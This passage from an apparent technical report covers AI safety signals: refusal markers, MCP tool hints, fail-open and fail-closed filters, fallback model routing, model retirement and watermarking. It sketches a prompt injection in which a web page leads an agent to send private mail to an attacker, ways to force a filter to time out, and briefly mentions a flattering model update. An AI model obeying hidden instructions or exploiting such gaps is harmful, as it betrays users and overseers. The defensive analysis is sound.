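A library that throws away unfamiliar blocks will therefore cause an error that somebody has to fix. If a library loses the ordinary refusal code, nothing else goes wrong, so the fault can last for years. The marker also doesn't break old apps, because an app receives it only after turning on the fallback option.

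The rejection happens only in some conversations. An app that saves only text sends back no thinking blocks, so it can probably drop the marker without triggering the rejection. For about an hour after a refusal, the API may also send further questions straight to the second model, and those replies contain no marker because no model refused. The app has to read the model's name and the usage record to find out that this happened.

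The API also can't check whether the app told the user that a different model had answered. An app could return the marker correctly every time and never tell them. OpenAI's interface for models that operate a computer has a similar gap. A proposed action can come with pending safety checks, which the app can return as acknowledged. An app could acknowledge every check automatically, so an acknowledgement doesn't prove that a person read the check.

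A milder penalty for dropping a signal may not be enough to protect it. OpenAI asks apps to return a label called "phase", which separates a model's commentary from its final answer, and warns that dropping it can make some models perform worse. A developer who sees slightly worse answers may never connect them to the missing label, while a rejected request is much easier to trace.

### Why tool descriptions are only hints

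The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools, such as a calendar or a file store. The server is the program that provides the tools, and the client is the agent's software. A server can attach true-or-false hints to each tool. For example, readOnlyHint means the tool changes nothing, and destructiveHint means its changes may delete or overwrite something.

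If a server gives no hints, the client is supposed to assume that the tool can change things and that the changes may be destructive. This is a good default for a safety signal because a client that follows the standard becomes more cautious if an intermediary loses every hint, whereas an app may become less cautious if an intermediary loses a refusal code. However, the project's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), acknowledges that many servers provide no hints and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the default.

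The hints can also be false. A malicious or careless server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only, and the protocol provides no way to check the label. The standard therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, who helped create MCP, asked during the review how a client could use a flag it can't trust.

Some hints are safer to believe than others. A server's operator has little to gain by labeling a harmless tool "destructive", so a client can reasonably show a warning whenever it receives that hint. A dishonest operator would fake the "read-only" hint, because a client may skip the approval prompt for a tool labeled that way. A client should skip the prompt only if there is another reason to trust the server, such as the user's own company running it.

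OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses the hints to decide when to ask for approval. Vaughan explains in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) that Codex's real protection comes from a sandbox and a separate set of rules. The Model Context Protocol blog draws the same distinction between a hint, which informs a decision, and a contract, which something has to enforce. A deployer who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out can get it by blocking the tool's network access, but not from a hint.

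The risk also depends on which other tools the agent has. A tool that searches email may be harmless alone, but an agent that can also read web pages and send messages could follow instructions hidden on a page and send private mail to an attacker. A hint attached to one tool can't describe this combination. Developers have proposed new hints that would help clients detect it, but a client that doesn't support the new hints won't act on them.

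### Do strict signals drive operators away?

A signal that breaks old software gives operators a reason to avoid the signal or the whole version that introduced it. Internet standards provide plenty of evidence for this. APNIC notes that many websites choose not to require encryption for outgoing mail because they would lose potential customers. When Yahoo told other mail services in 2014 to reject messages that failed an authenticity check, it caused many complaints and malfunctions, partly because mailing lists routinely alter messages in ways that make them fail the check. Similarly, some software couldn't process the web certificate extension that limits an issuer to certain domains, so industry rules allowed issuers to leave it non-critical until support was widespread.

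Strict rules can also turn a setup mistake into lost mail. Ashiq and colleagues found faults in 29.6% of about 68,000 domains that had set up MTA-STS. Most of these faults only weakened the protection, but 640 domains, just under 1% of the total, would have lost mail from any sender that followed the rules. The researchers also surveyed 117 email administrators, and 48.8% gave operational complexity as a reason for not using the standard.

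Leniency also has drawbacks. Some servers in the domain name system (DNS), which translates web addresses into numbers, couldn't handle an extension called EDNS. Other software worked around the fault by turning the extension off for those servers, so their operators had little reason to fix them. In 2019, software makers agreed that they would all remove the workaround at the same time. Thomson and Pauly report that this succeeded but took enormous effort to coordinate and made a small number of sites unreachable for most people.

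How much a strict signal breaks depends on how often it appears. An intolerant TLS server could fail on every connection from an updated client. A critical flag on a refusal would affect only the requests that a classifier stops, which weren't going to get a complete answer anyway. If a classifier stops one request in 1,000, an old app would still work for the other 999. The objection is therefore fairly weak for refusals, but much stronger for a signal attached to every reply, such as a label identifying text as AI-generated. If that label were critical, an old app would fail every time, and its operator would probably stay with the previous version.

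Operators can avoid upgrading only while the previous version is available. Suppose 1,000 apps use a hosted model and 300 of them ignore refusals. The provider makes refusals strict in its next model. Of the 300 operators, 250 fix their apps and 50 stay on the old model. The number of apps that handle refusals rises from 700 to 950, but the other 50 also miss any other safeguards the new model adds. The provider can eventually move them by retiring the old model, unless that model is open-weight.

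Providers can also reduce the number of operators who want to stay on old software. In 2025, Anthropic added a stop code for answers cut off because the model's working memory is full. Newer models return it by default, while apps on earlier models receive it only if they request it. Operators have to test their apps when they change models anyway, so that is a convenient time to introduce a new code. Pardue and colleagues recommend similar timing for GREASE, because when something fails, people tend to blame whoever made the latest change, even if the fault is in older software.

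A testing period, like the one in MTA-STS, lets operators find faults before strict rules take effect, but some may never leave it. URIports regards testing mode as a temporary phase because the share of domains using it has stayed at about 45% for three years. That share would also stay the same if no domain left testing mode and about 45% of new domains chose it. An AI provider could avoid this uncertainty by announcing the end date when the testing period begins, and by sending each deployer a count of the refusals its app has mishandled. The provider can't see the customer's screen, but it can see when an app resends a refused conversation unchanged.

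## Deciding what happens when a feature is missing or refused

Even an app that reads every safety signal correctly needs a rule for what to do when, for example, a safety classifier declines a request or can't be reached. The app can fail open, which means carrying on without the check, fail closed, which means stopping, or switch to a fallback, which is a planned and more limited way of working. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks.

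In engineering, graceful degradation means that a system keeps working with reduced abilities after it loses a part. When the missing part is a safety feature, the system should turn off abilities rather than run them unprotected. For example, a bank's chatbot that can't reach its safety filter might stop discussing investments but still give customers branch opening hours.

Some commercial filters fail open by default. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* warns that if the filter on its Azure OpenAI service is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The reply has the usual success status and includes an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered". A deployer can make its app fail closed by withholding any reply that contains this object. An app that doesn't check for the object fails open, and its programmers may never have considered whether it should.

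Google's screening service, Model Armor, handles failures differently in different products. On the platform where developers call Google's models, a request continues unscreened if Model Armor is unreachable or has an error, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. In Google's workplace assistant, administrators can choose whether queries continue unscreened or are blocked (fail closed). If they set it up through the API without choosing, it fails closed by default, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise*. Blocked queries don't count as breaches of Google's service agreement in either mode, so a customer whose assistant fails closed has to absorb the interruption.

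### Choosing by harm and frequency

A designer can choose between these options as follows:

1. List the kinds of request that depend on the safety feature.
2. For each kind, estimate the harm of acting without the feature. This is *qH*, where *q* is the chance that the feature would have stopped something harmful and *H* is the size of that harm.
3. Estimate *S*, the harm of stopping, including the harm from whatever people do instead.
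4. Fail open if *qH* is less than *S*, and fail closed if it is greater.
5. Multiply the smaller figure by the number of requests that arrive in a year while the feature is down. A fallback can't save more than this, so build one only if it would save more than it costs.
6. Ask whether anyone who would benefit from the failure can cause it. If so, *q* will be much higher during failures than at other times.

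How often a feature fails affects whether a fallback is worth building and whether operators will tolerate the feature. A filter that stops the whole service every week gives them a good reason to remove it. The failure rate doesn't affect step 4, because it multiplies both harms equally.

Stopping can do great harm. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes two incidents on the company's network, which carries traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025, the network had serious failures for about two hours and ten minutes, and on 5 December it failed to serve 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. The November outage began with a faulty update to a classifier that detects bots. Cloudflare has since changed its systems so that they reject an unreadable update and keep using the last version that worked, which it calls failing stale. If no old version is available, the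 bot classifier fails open.

Failing stale is often the best option for an AI filter too, because last week's classifier probably catches most of what this week's would. This helps when an update is faulty, but if the app loses contact with the classifier, it helps only if the deployer keeps its own copy. Cloudflare's decision to fail open as a last resort makes more sense for blocking bots than for blocking, say, instructions for making a weapon, where a single unfiltered answer could do serious harm.

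### A clinic's assistant

Suppose a clinic has an AI assistant that answers patients' messages, and a safety classifier on another company's servers checks each reply for dangerous medical advice. Over a year, 500 messages arrive while the clinic can't reach the classifier. Of these, 300 are about appointments and 200 are about symptoms or medicines. All the figures here are invented.

If the assistant fails open, patients get unchecked replies. Suppose one medical reply in 500 is dangerous, the classifier would have caught it, and the average harm is $20,000. Each unchecked medical reply then does an average of $40 in harm. Replies about appointments carry almost no risk.

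If the assistant fails closed, patients have to phone. Each appointment call costs $5 in time and annoyance, and each medical call costs $10.

As a fallback, the clinic could replace the chat box with an ordinary booking form, the nurse's phone number and a notice to call emergency services for urgent symptoms. The form is slightly less convenient than the assistant, at a cost of $1 per patient.

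| Choice | 300 appointment messages | 200 medical messages | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | about $0 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Fail closed | $1,500 | $2,000 | $3,500 |
| Booking form and nurse's number | $300 | $2,000 | $2,300 |

The fallback saves $1,200 a year compared with failing closed, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that to build and maintain. If the clinic lost contact a tenth as often, the fallback would save only $120, and the clinic should probably fail closed. Failing open would be the cheapest choice only if fewer than about one medical reply in 1,740 were dangerous. The clinic can estimate that rate by reviewing what the classifier blocks on ordinary days.

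These totals count harm to everyone. Suppose the clinic bears only a tenth of the harm from dangerous replies, but the full cost of the phone calls and the form, through staff time and lost patients. Failing open would then cost it $800, less than either alternative. So a provider that lets deployers choose should expect some of them to fail open when they shouldn't, which is a good argument for making the feature fail closed by default.

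The clinic might prefer to let the assistant keep answering appointment messages and block only medical ones. But then it would need a way to tell them apart, and a patient who wants an appointment may mention chest pain in the same message. If the missing classifier also did the sorting, this fallback would fail too. The booking form still works because it doesn't use the model.

Stopping may also do more harm at night. If nobody answers the nurse's phone, a patient may guess at a dose, so the clinic needs to display a different number after hours. Staff should test the whole arrangement by disconnecting the classifier and checking what a patient would see.

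### When an attacker can cause the failure

The clinic's figures assume that the classifier fails at random. Web browsers had a similar check that attackers could make fail at will. Each website's certificate is tied to a secret key. If somebody steals the key, the company that issued the certificate can revoke it, declaring it invalid before it expires. Browsers used to check with the issuer that each certificate was still valid, but if they got no reply, they loaded the page anyway.

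Browser makers had good reasons to let revocation checks fail open. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post by the Chrome engineer Adam Langley, describes networks that make people log in on a secure page and block all other traffic, including revocation checks, until they do. A browser that failed closed could never load the login page. In ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), Langley adds that if browsers failed closed, anyone who overwhelmed a certificate issuer's servers could make many websites unreachable.

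But a thief can use a stolen certificate only by intercepting the victim's traffic, and someone who can do that can usually block the revocation check too. Langley compares the check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Even when there was no attack, a successful check took a median of about 300 milliseconds and revealed to the issuer which sites people were visiting.

Kirk Hall, who worked in the certificate industry, defended the checks in a 2017 email discussion, *Certificate lifetimes*. He argued that even if 10% of queries got no timely answer, warning users in the other 90% would greatly improve security. That would be true if failures were random, but an attacker who can block the check can bring its success rate close to zero in the cases that matter.

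Failing open is more useful when the attacker can't block the check. Langley's example is a program signed with a stolen key and sent by email. The sender may not control the recipient's internet connection, so the revocation check will probably get through.

An AI filter that fails open when it is too slow could have the same weakness as the browsers. A user who found a kind of message that reliably made the filter time out could switch it off. A designer should therefore test the filter with very long and unusual inputs, and make it fail closed when one user's requests time out repeatedly.

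### Credentials that expire by themselves

Chrome's engineers replaced most online checks with a list of important revocations that Chrome downloads regularly. An attacker would have to block these downloads continuously from the moment of revocation, which is much harder than blocking one check during an attack. But the list covered only a small share of revoked certificates.

Expiry works better because every certificate contains an end date, and the browser needs only a clock to check it. An attacker has no message to block, and nobody has to notice the theft. In April 2025, certificate issuers and browser makers voted 29 to 0, with five abstentions, to shorten the maximum certificate lifetime in stages (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). The table uses Helme's published schedule. Its last column assumes that the certificate has the maximum lifetime and that a thief steals the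 key at a random point during it.

| Certificate issued | Maximum lifetime | Average time a thief can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

Some certificates already have much shorter lifetimes. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, uses 90 days by default and plans to shorten this to 64 days on 10 February 2027 and 45 days on 16 February 2028 (Linuxiac, *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days by 2028*). Since January 2026 it has also offered certificates that last 160 hours (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). These don't include an address for checking revocation (ISRG, *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert*). They are optional, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them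 the default.

A shorter certificate lifetime leaves less time to fix a failed renewal. If software renews a certificate two-thirds of the way through its life, as Linuxiac recommends for some setups, the operator of a 45-day certificate has 15 days to fix a problem. With a 160-hour certificate, the operator has about 53 hours, which could pass over a long weekend.

Operators who can't automate renewal may give up on certificates. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes a warning from TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer that abstained from the vote, that some websites might go back to unencrypted connections. Browsers warn users much more alarmingly about an expired certificate than about an unencrypted site, so a struggling operator could make the warning less noticeable by removing encryption. Operators have until 2029 to automate, which should help.

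### Anthropic's server-side fallback

Anthropic uses the name server-side fallback for the option, still in beta, that lets a second Claude model answer a declined request. In its default form, it works as follows:

1. The app sends its request with the fallback option turned on.
2. A classifier declines the request and usually assigns it a category, such as "cyber" or "bio".
3. The API looks up the model that Anthropic recommends for that category and runs the same request on it.
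4. The app receives one response, which names the model that answered.
5. If Anthropic recommends no model for that category, the refusal stands. It also stands if the second model is overloaded or the deployer has used up its allowance, though it may then name a model to try directly.

Step 5 is graceful degradation. Under heavy load, the user loses the second answer, but the API always runs the classifier. Anthropic advises deployers to reserve enough capacity on the second model for the refusals they expect.

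Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to what that model can do. A weaker model may be allowed to answer a cybersecurity question that a stronger one may not, because its answer would be less useful to an attacker. The protection therefore depends on Anthropic judging the weaker model's abilities correctly. If the classifier stops the stronger model's answer partway through a stream, the weaker model continues from that text and could build on a start it could not have produced alone. When the app isn't streaming, the weaker model starts afresh, which seems safer.

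A fallback answer helps the operator mainly by making false alarms cheaper. In the earlier example, 400 false alarms at $5 each cost the operator $2,000, more than the $900 the feature was worth to it. If a fallback answer cut the cost of each false alarm to $1, the total would fall to $400, and the operator would have a reason to keep the feature even if the classifier were no more accurate.

Naming the model that answered also helps a deployer who sees worse answers find out that a safeguard caused them, instead of blaming the whole product. Deployers who need to test every model they use can name up to three fallbacks themselves, but only from a list that Anthropic permits, so they can't use the feature to send declined requests to a model that Anthropic considers unsuitable.

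#### Sticky routing

Sticky routing is Anthropic's term for sending later questions straight to the second model for about an hour. Without it, if a customer asked 15 more questions after a refusal, the first model would probably decline them all, because the refused question stays in the conversation. Each reply would also take longer, because the API would have to wait for the refusal before trying the second model. That delay might well lead a deployer to look for a model without the classifier.

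Harmless questions later in the conversation also go to the second model, which may answer them less well. This drawback is small because the effect is limited to one conversation and lasts about an hour. The API stores a hash of the conversation instead of its text, so deployers who worry about data retention have less reason to object.

#### Which refusals cost money

Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output. These are refusals in the "bio" category, refusals of requests that could help someone develop a competing AI model, and refusals of requests that try to extract Claude's private reasoning. It doesn't charge for such refusals in the "cyber" category or in the general category that covers other harms. Anthropic says it charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and only where it has measured few false alarms.

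This is a sensible way to divide the cost. Someone who tries 100,000 wordings of a request for a dangerous lab method pays for each one, while a security firm whose legitimate work often triggers the "cyber" classifier doesn't pay for the classifier's mistakes. But false alarms can be rare on average and still common for a few customers. A vaccine company might receive many of the mistaken "bio" refusals and pay for each one, which would give it a strong reason to switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

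If a classifier stops a reply partway through, Anthropic charges for the input and for the text already sent, although it tells deployers to discard that text. Retrying on a second model can add another cost, because that model has no stored copy of the conversation and providers charge more for storing text than for rereading stored text. Anthropic gives most deployers a credit so that they don't pay for storage twice. On Amazon's cloud service, a deployer has to use the credit within five minutes and resend the conversation unchanged, according to AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*. If the credit fails, the deployer can still retry at the normal price.

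Deployers can easily leave gaps in this arrangement. Server-side fallback doesn't cover batch jobs or Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the models with a classifier. If a tool calls a model while answering a request, that call doesn't inherit the fallback setting. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and setting an alert for when the gap between them grows.

### How users reacted to OpenAI's rerouting

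OpenAI also sends some sensitive requests to a different model, but at first it told users much less about the switch. In September 2025, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason at length before answering. Its example was a user in acute distress, and the change applied "regardless of which model a person first selected" (quoted in Reece, 2025).

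By the end of the month, OpenAI was testing the system on emotional topics more broadly. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time. ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked.

Many paying users objected. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that they couldn't turn the system off and often couldn't tell when it was active. One complained of "silent overrides" and said adults should be able to choose the model that suits them. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber described being stuck on a more restricted model whatever the topic. That could have been a fault rather than the intended design, but the user had no easy way to find out.

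These complaints don't show what most users thought. The Decoder points out that the objectors were mostly highly engaged users, while OpenAI had designed the system for a broader audience, many of whom never choose a model. The demand for an off switch is hard to satisfy, because someone in acute distress might use it. But OpenAI could have met the objection to secrecy by showing the model's name beside each answer. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* had already argued that AI companies should offer transparency wherever they can't offer control.

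OpenAI had a similar problem in February 2026 with Codex, its coding agent. When its classifiers detected suspicious cybersecurity activity, OpenAI sent requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, only the newest test version of the command-line program displayed a notice at first, although the model's name appeared in the logs. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), one developer describes noticing that Codex suddenly felt slower and different, then finding GPT-5.2 in the logs.

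OpenAI also applied some of these checks to whole accounts, so a false alarm could affect unrelated work. Users could regain access by verifying their identity, and OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases. Anthropic's design is better for honest users because it names the model in every response and limits the effect to one conversation.

### End dates for old models and clients

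A provider can set expiry dates to stop old deployments from running indefinitely without new safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a "deprecated" model still works but has a retirement date, and requests to a "retired" model fail. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model (Anthropic's *模型棄用*).

Deployers who ignore every announcement still notice when a model is retired, because their apps stop working. For example, Make, a service for automating office tasks, warned customers that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after 15 June 2026 (Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*). Someone who built such a workflow a year earlier may have forgotten that it depends on a particular model, but an error would at least remind them.

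An intermediary can shorten the notice customers get before a model is withdrawn. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* gives customers of its hosting service 14 days, though it may follow the developer's schedule for commercial models. Two weeks is not long to test a replacement, especially for a small organisation with no programmer.

Permission to use a model with fewer safeguards can also expire. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security professionals access to models that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. Existing individual users had to meet new requirements by 1 October 2026, including using a physical security key, or lose that access (OpenAI). Anyone who turns off the required account security can lose approval and has to reapply. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older model for this work, from its API on 1 February 2027.

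Daybreak also handles old client software well. An app gets fewer refusals from a model such as GPT-6.1 Terra only if its request includes a particular field. If the field is missing, the standard safeguards apply. Codex's command-line program can turn Daybreak on only from version 0.163.0, so older copies keep the standard safeguards. Whenever possible, designers should make safeguards the default and require new software to request an exception, because old software can't be relied on to request a safeguard that didn't exist when it was written.

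The maker of a talking toy could use the same approach by giving each toy a credential that lasts 30 days. If the company closed and stopped renewing the credentials, the toys would lose AI conversation but could still play recorded songs. This works only if the model runs on a server that checks the credential, because anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model can delete the check.

### What retirement costs users

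Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, people who value that model have to move to another one and researchers can no longer study it. The company retires models mainly to free up computing capacity for new ones, and only partly for safety.

Users objected strongly when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and replaced it with GPT-5. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for paying users. OpenAI (2026) explains that some of them needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then, only 0.1% of users chose the model on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

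Some of those users had practical reasons to stay. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. People described spending a lot of time learning the model's quirks and building their work around its answers, and one called the sudden removal in August a huge blow to business. They also objected to losing the choice. The posts come from people upset enough to campaign, so they show what the losses were like but not how common they were.

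Other users had become attached to GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The users who most need a safer replacement may then resist it hardest. A provider should still consider their distress when deciding how quickly to act.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which studied reactions in the first 48 hours after the August change, recommends gradual rollouts, clear retirement dates and a short period in which both models are available. OpenAI similarly lets organisations turn on older models for a limited time while they adapt (OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). A longer overlap would be harder to justify if the old model were dangerous, and the provider might have to withdraw it at once, as OpenAI did with its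 flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

Retiring a model can also push users towards versions with fewer safeguards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own replacements before the February deadline. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it available to developers through the API. An app built on the API could give users much the same companion, but it would not reroute sensitive conversations as ChatGPT did unless its maker added a similar feature.

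## Marking content so that the mark survives copying and editing

A provider can retire a model or refuse a request, but it can't withdraw a picture or essay that somebody has already published. For people to find out later that an AI made it, the evidence has to stay with the content or be stored where they can look it up. Designers can use three layers: signed metadata, a watermark, and a fingerprint or log that the provider keeps.

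### Three layers and what destroys them

Content Credentials, the signed metadata of the C2PA standard, depend on a hash. When a generator makes a picture, it also writes a manifest, which can name the tool that made the picture and list any edits. The generator puts a hash of the picture in the manifest and signs the manifest. A checking tool later recalculates the hash. If anyone has altered the picture without signing a new manifest, the two hashes won't match.

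Tying a provenance record to a file's exact bytes makes the record hard to fake but easy to lose. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) points out that the link breaks if the bytes change. Re-saving a picture changes its bytes even if the picture looks identical.

A watermark can survive copying and editing because it is part of the content. To watermark an image, software encodes a number in tiny changes to many pixels. Google and OpenAI both use a watermark called SynthID for images (Simons, 2026, *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*).

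A fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from how a picture looks or a recording sounds. Similar pictures get similar fingerprints, so a fingerprint can still match after a small edit that would completely change an ordinary hash. The provider keeps the fingerprints in a database rather than in the file, so platforms can't strip them. A provider could do something similar for text by logging everything its model writes, but it would have to store its customers' conversations.

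| Layer | What it can show | What destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Who signed the record, and whether the file has changed since | Screenshots, re-saving, platforms that delete metadata |
| Watermark | That a particular generator probably made or processed the content | Heavy cropping or compression of images, complete rewriting of text |
| Fingerprint or log | That the content closely resembles something in the database | Edits that change the overall look or sound, or the loss of the database |

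### Using a watermark or fingerprint to recover lost metadata

A watermark or fingerprint can lead a viewer back to a manifest that a platform deleted. C2PA calls this a soft binding. It works as follows:

1. The generator makes a picture and adds a watermark that contains an identifier.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the watermarked picture.
3. It writes the identifier and fingerprint into the manifest, signs it, attaches it to the picture, and stores a copy in an online database.
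4. Somebody posts the picture on a platform that deletes the manifest.
5. A viewer's checking tool finds no manifest, so it reads the identifier from the watermark and looks up the stored copy. If it can't read the watermark, it calculates the picture's fingerprint and searches for the closest match.

*Content Credentials* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, calls metadata with both of these backups "Durable Content Credentials".

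The order of the first two steps matters because a watermark can change the fingerprint. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that after watermarking, 62% of pictures no longer matched their originals when compared using ISCC, a standard fingerprint. With PDQ, another common fingerprint, 0.3% no longer matched.

The checking tool also has to support the method the generator used. In September 2026, C2PA's list contained 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints. A tool that no longer gets updates will miss any method added later.

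A wrong match may be worse than no match, because it attaches somebody else's record to the picture. Wrong matches become more likely as the database grows. Suppose each comparison has a one in 10 million chance of producing a false match. A database of 100,000 pictures would then produce about one false match per 100 searches, and a database of 10 million would produce about one per search. To bring the larger database down to one per 100 searches, the chance of a false match per comparison would have to fall to one in a billion, which is lower than Kazempourradi and colleagues could measure.

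Watermarks can also produce false matches. The TrustMark watermark corrects errors in its identifier, which helps it survive compression but can also turn random noise into a valid-looking identifier. When researchers checked 85 unmarked pictures in four forms each, TrustMark reported a watermark in at least one form of 5.9% to 15.3% of the pictures, depending on which of its four versions they used. Testing for one expected identifier, rather than any valid one, produced no false matches. A checking tool could get the expected identifier from a fingerprint search, then use the watermark to confirm the match.

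Somebody could also create a false match on purpose, for example to give a fake picture a news agency's credentials. The fingerprint that was best at recognising altered pictures was also the easiest to fool. By changing the pixels slightly, the researchers made 87% of unrelated pictures match a chosen target. With PDQ, another fingerprint, they managed only 6%, even with much larger changes.

Young and colleagues modelled 60 combinations of metadata, watermarks and fingerprints in a study for Microsoft. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* reports that only 20 gave what they call high-confidence authentication. All 20 required either an intact manifest that matched the file or a watermark that led to a stored manifest, so a fingerprint match alone was not enough.

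### How well watermarks survive editing

In July 2026, Meta released a preview of a tool that detects Content Seal, the invisible watermark in pictures from its Muse Image model. The Indian Express reports that Reuters tested the tool on 40 of these pictures. The tool verified all 40 originals, but after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size, it failed to verify 22 (55%). Meta's website said the tool could identify cropped images. Meta responded that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal.

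With only 40 pictures, the true failure rate for crops like these could plausibly be between about 40% and 70%. Lighter cropping would probably do less damage, but people often crop this heavily for ordinary reasons, such as to show one face from a group.

Kazempourradi and colleagues at the company Original Pictures Technologies tested a wider range of watermarks in October 2026. They used only methods with publicly available models, so their results don't cover SynthID. The leading image watermarks kept about 99% or more of their bits after ordinary JPEG compression. But when the researchers kept only the middle quarter of each picture, TrustMark and Video Seal did no better than guessing, which gets 50% of bits right. PixelSeal got 83% right and WAM got 96%.

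A few wrong bits can prevent a tool from recovering a watermark's identifier. At the setting the researchers rated best, PixelSeal kept 98.8% of its bits after compression, but all 256 were correct in only 32% of pictures. Keeping 98.8% of the bits is enough to confirm an expected identifier, but a tool looking up an unknown one needs every bit to be correct or a way to correct the errors.

Making a watermark stronger doesn't always help it survive. At a moderate strength, Video Seal kept all its bits after ordinary video compression. At nearly three times that strength, it kept 95%, and the picture quality was much worse. One proposed explanation is that compression damages a very strong pattern and that the detector had not been trained on one.

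Whether a watermark survives can also depend on how the content is transmitted. Two versions of the audio watermark AudioSeal performed almost equally well after MP3 compression. But when the researchers reduced the recordings to roughly telephone quality, one version kept 99.9% of its bits and the other did no better than guessing. Designers who want to mark cloned voices would need to test the watermark over a phone line.

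Fingerprints have similar weaknesses. When the researchers cropped each picture to the middle 70% of its width and height, the PDQ fingerprint no longer found any of the originals. A fingerprint based on DINOv2, a general image-recognition model, still found 91% of them.

Cost is unlikely to be the main reason for leaving these marks out. At the cloud prices the researchers used, the cheapest suitable image watermark would cost about $2.50 per million one-megapixel pictures. Fingerprinting a million pictures with PDQ would cost about $1.29. These figures exclude storage and other running costs.

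Tests with ordinary edits can't show how well a watermark resists deliberate removal. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 image watermarks against 34 kinds of alteration and attack. A separate experiment added a second watermark on top of the first, and some watermarks that survived ordinary edits well were highly vulnerable to this.

### How much a second layer adds

Suppose metadata survives half the time and a watermark survives 45% of the time, as in Reuters' cropped pictures. If the losses are independent, a picture loses both 27.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.55) and keeps at least one 72.5% of the time.

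But the losses may not be independent. Someone who crops a picture usually saves it as a new file, and the software may delete the metadata when it saves. If the watermark survived only in pictures that also kept their metadata, at least one mark would survive in 50% of pictures. At the other extreme, if the two never survived in the same picture, the figure would be 95%.

Kazempourradi and colleagues measured this overlap for watermarks and fingerprints. They put watermarked pictures through 35 kinds of edit, then tried to identify the copies. The TrustMark watermark identified 62% and a DINOv2 fingerprint identified 61%. At least one of the two succeeded for 69% of copies, compared with the 85% expected if their failures had been independent. The figure was lower because large crops, large rotations and pasting a picture into another one defeated both.

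The fingerprint added only seven percentage points. For video, where the watermark passed 92% of tests, the fingerprint added almost nothing. For audio, the fingerprint identified 67% of copies and the watermark only 24%, though the watermark helped with telephone-quality sound and loud background noise. A designer should choose a second layer that survives the edits that destroy the first, even if another option has a higher overall survival rate.

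These percentages give every kind of edit equal weight, and some of the edits were severe. People compress pictures far more often than they rotate them by 15 degrees, so real survival rates could be quite different. A designer can get a better estimate by weighting each edit by how often users make it.

### How SynthID-Text marks text

Metadata is little use for text because people copy the words without the file. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would mark the words themselves, using a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the company did this to comply with the EU AI Act. The company applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region.

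A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, then normally uses a random number to choose among them. SynthID-Text changes where the randomness comes from:

1. The model calculates its probabilities as usual. After "The weather today was cold and", it might give "overcast" and "grey" a 50% chance each.
2. The software combines a secret key with the last few tokens to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The scores look random, but anyone with the key can calculate them again.
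3. The software draws two candidates at random, using the model's probabilities. It may draw the same word twice.
4. The candidate with the higher score wins. If the scores are equal, the software picks one at random.
5. The full method starts with more candidates and runs several rounds, like a knockout tournament, with new scores in each round. The final winner becomes the next token.

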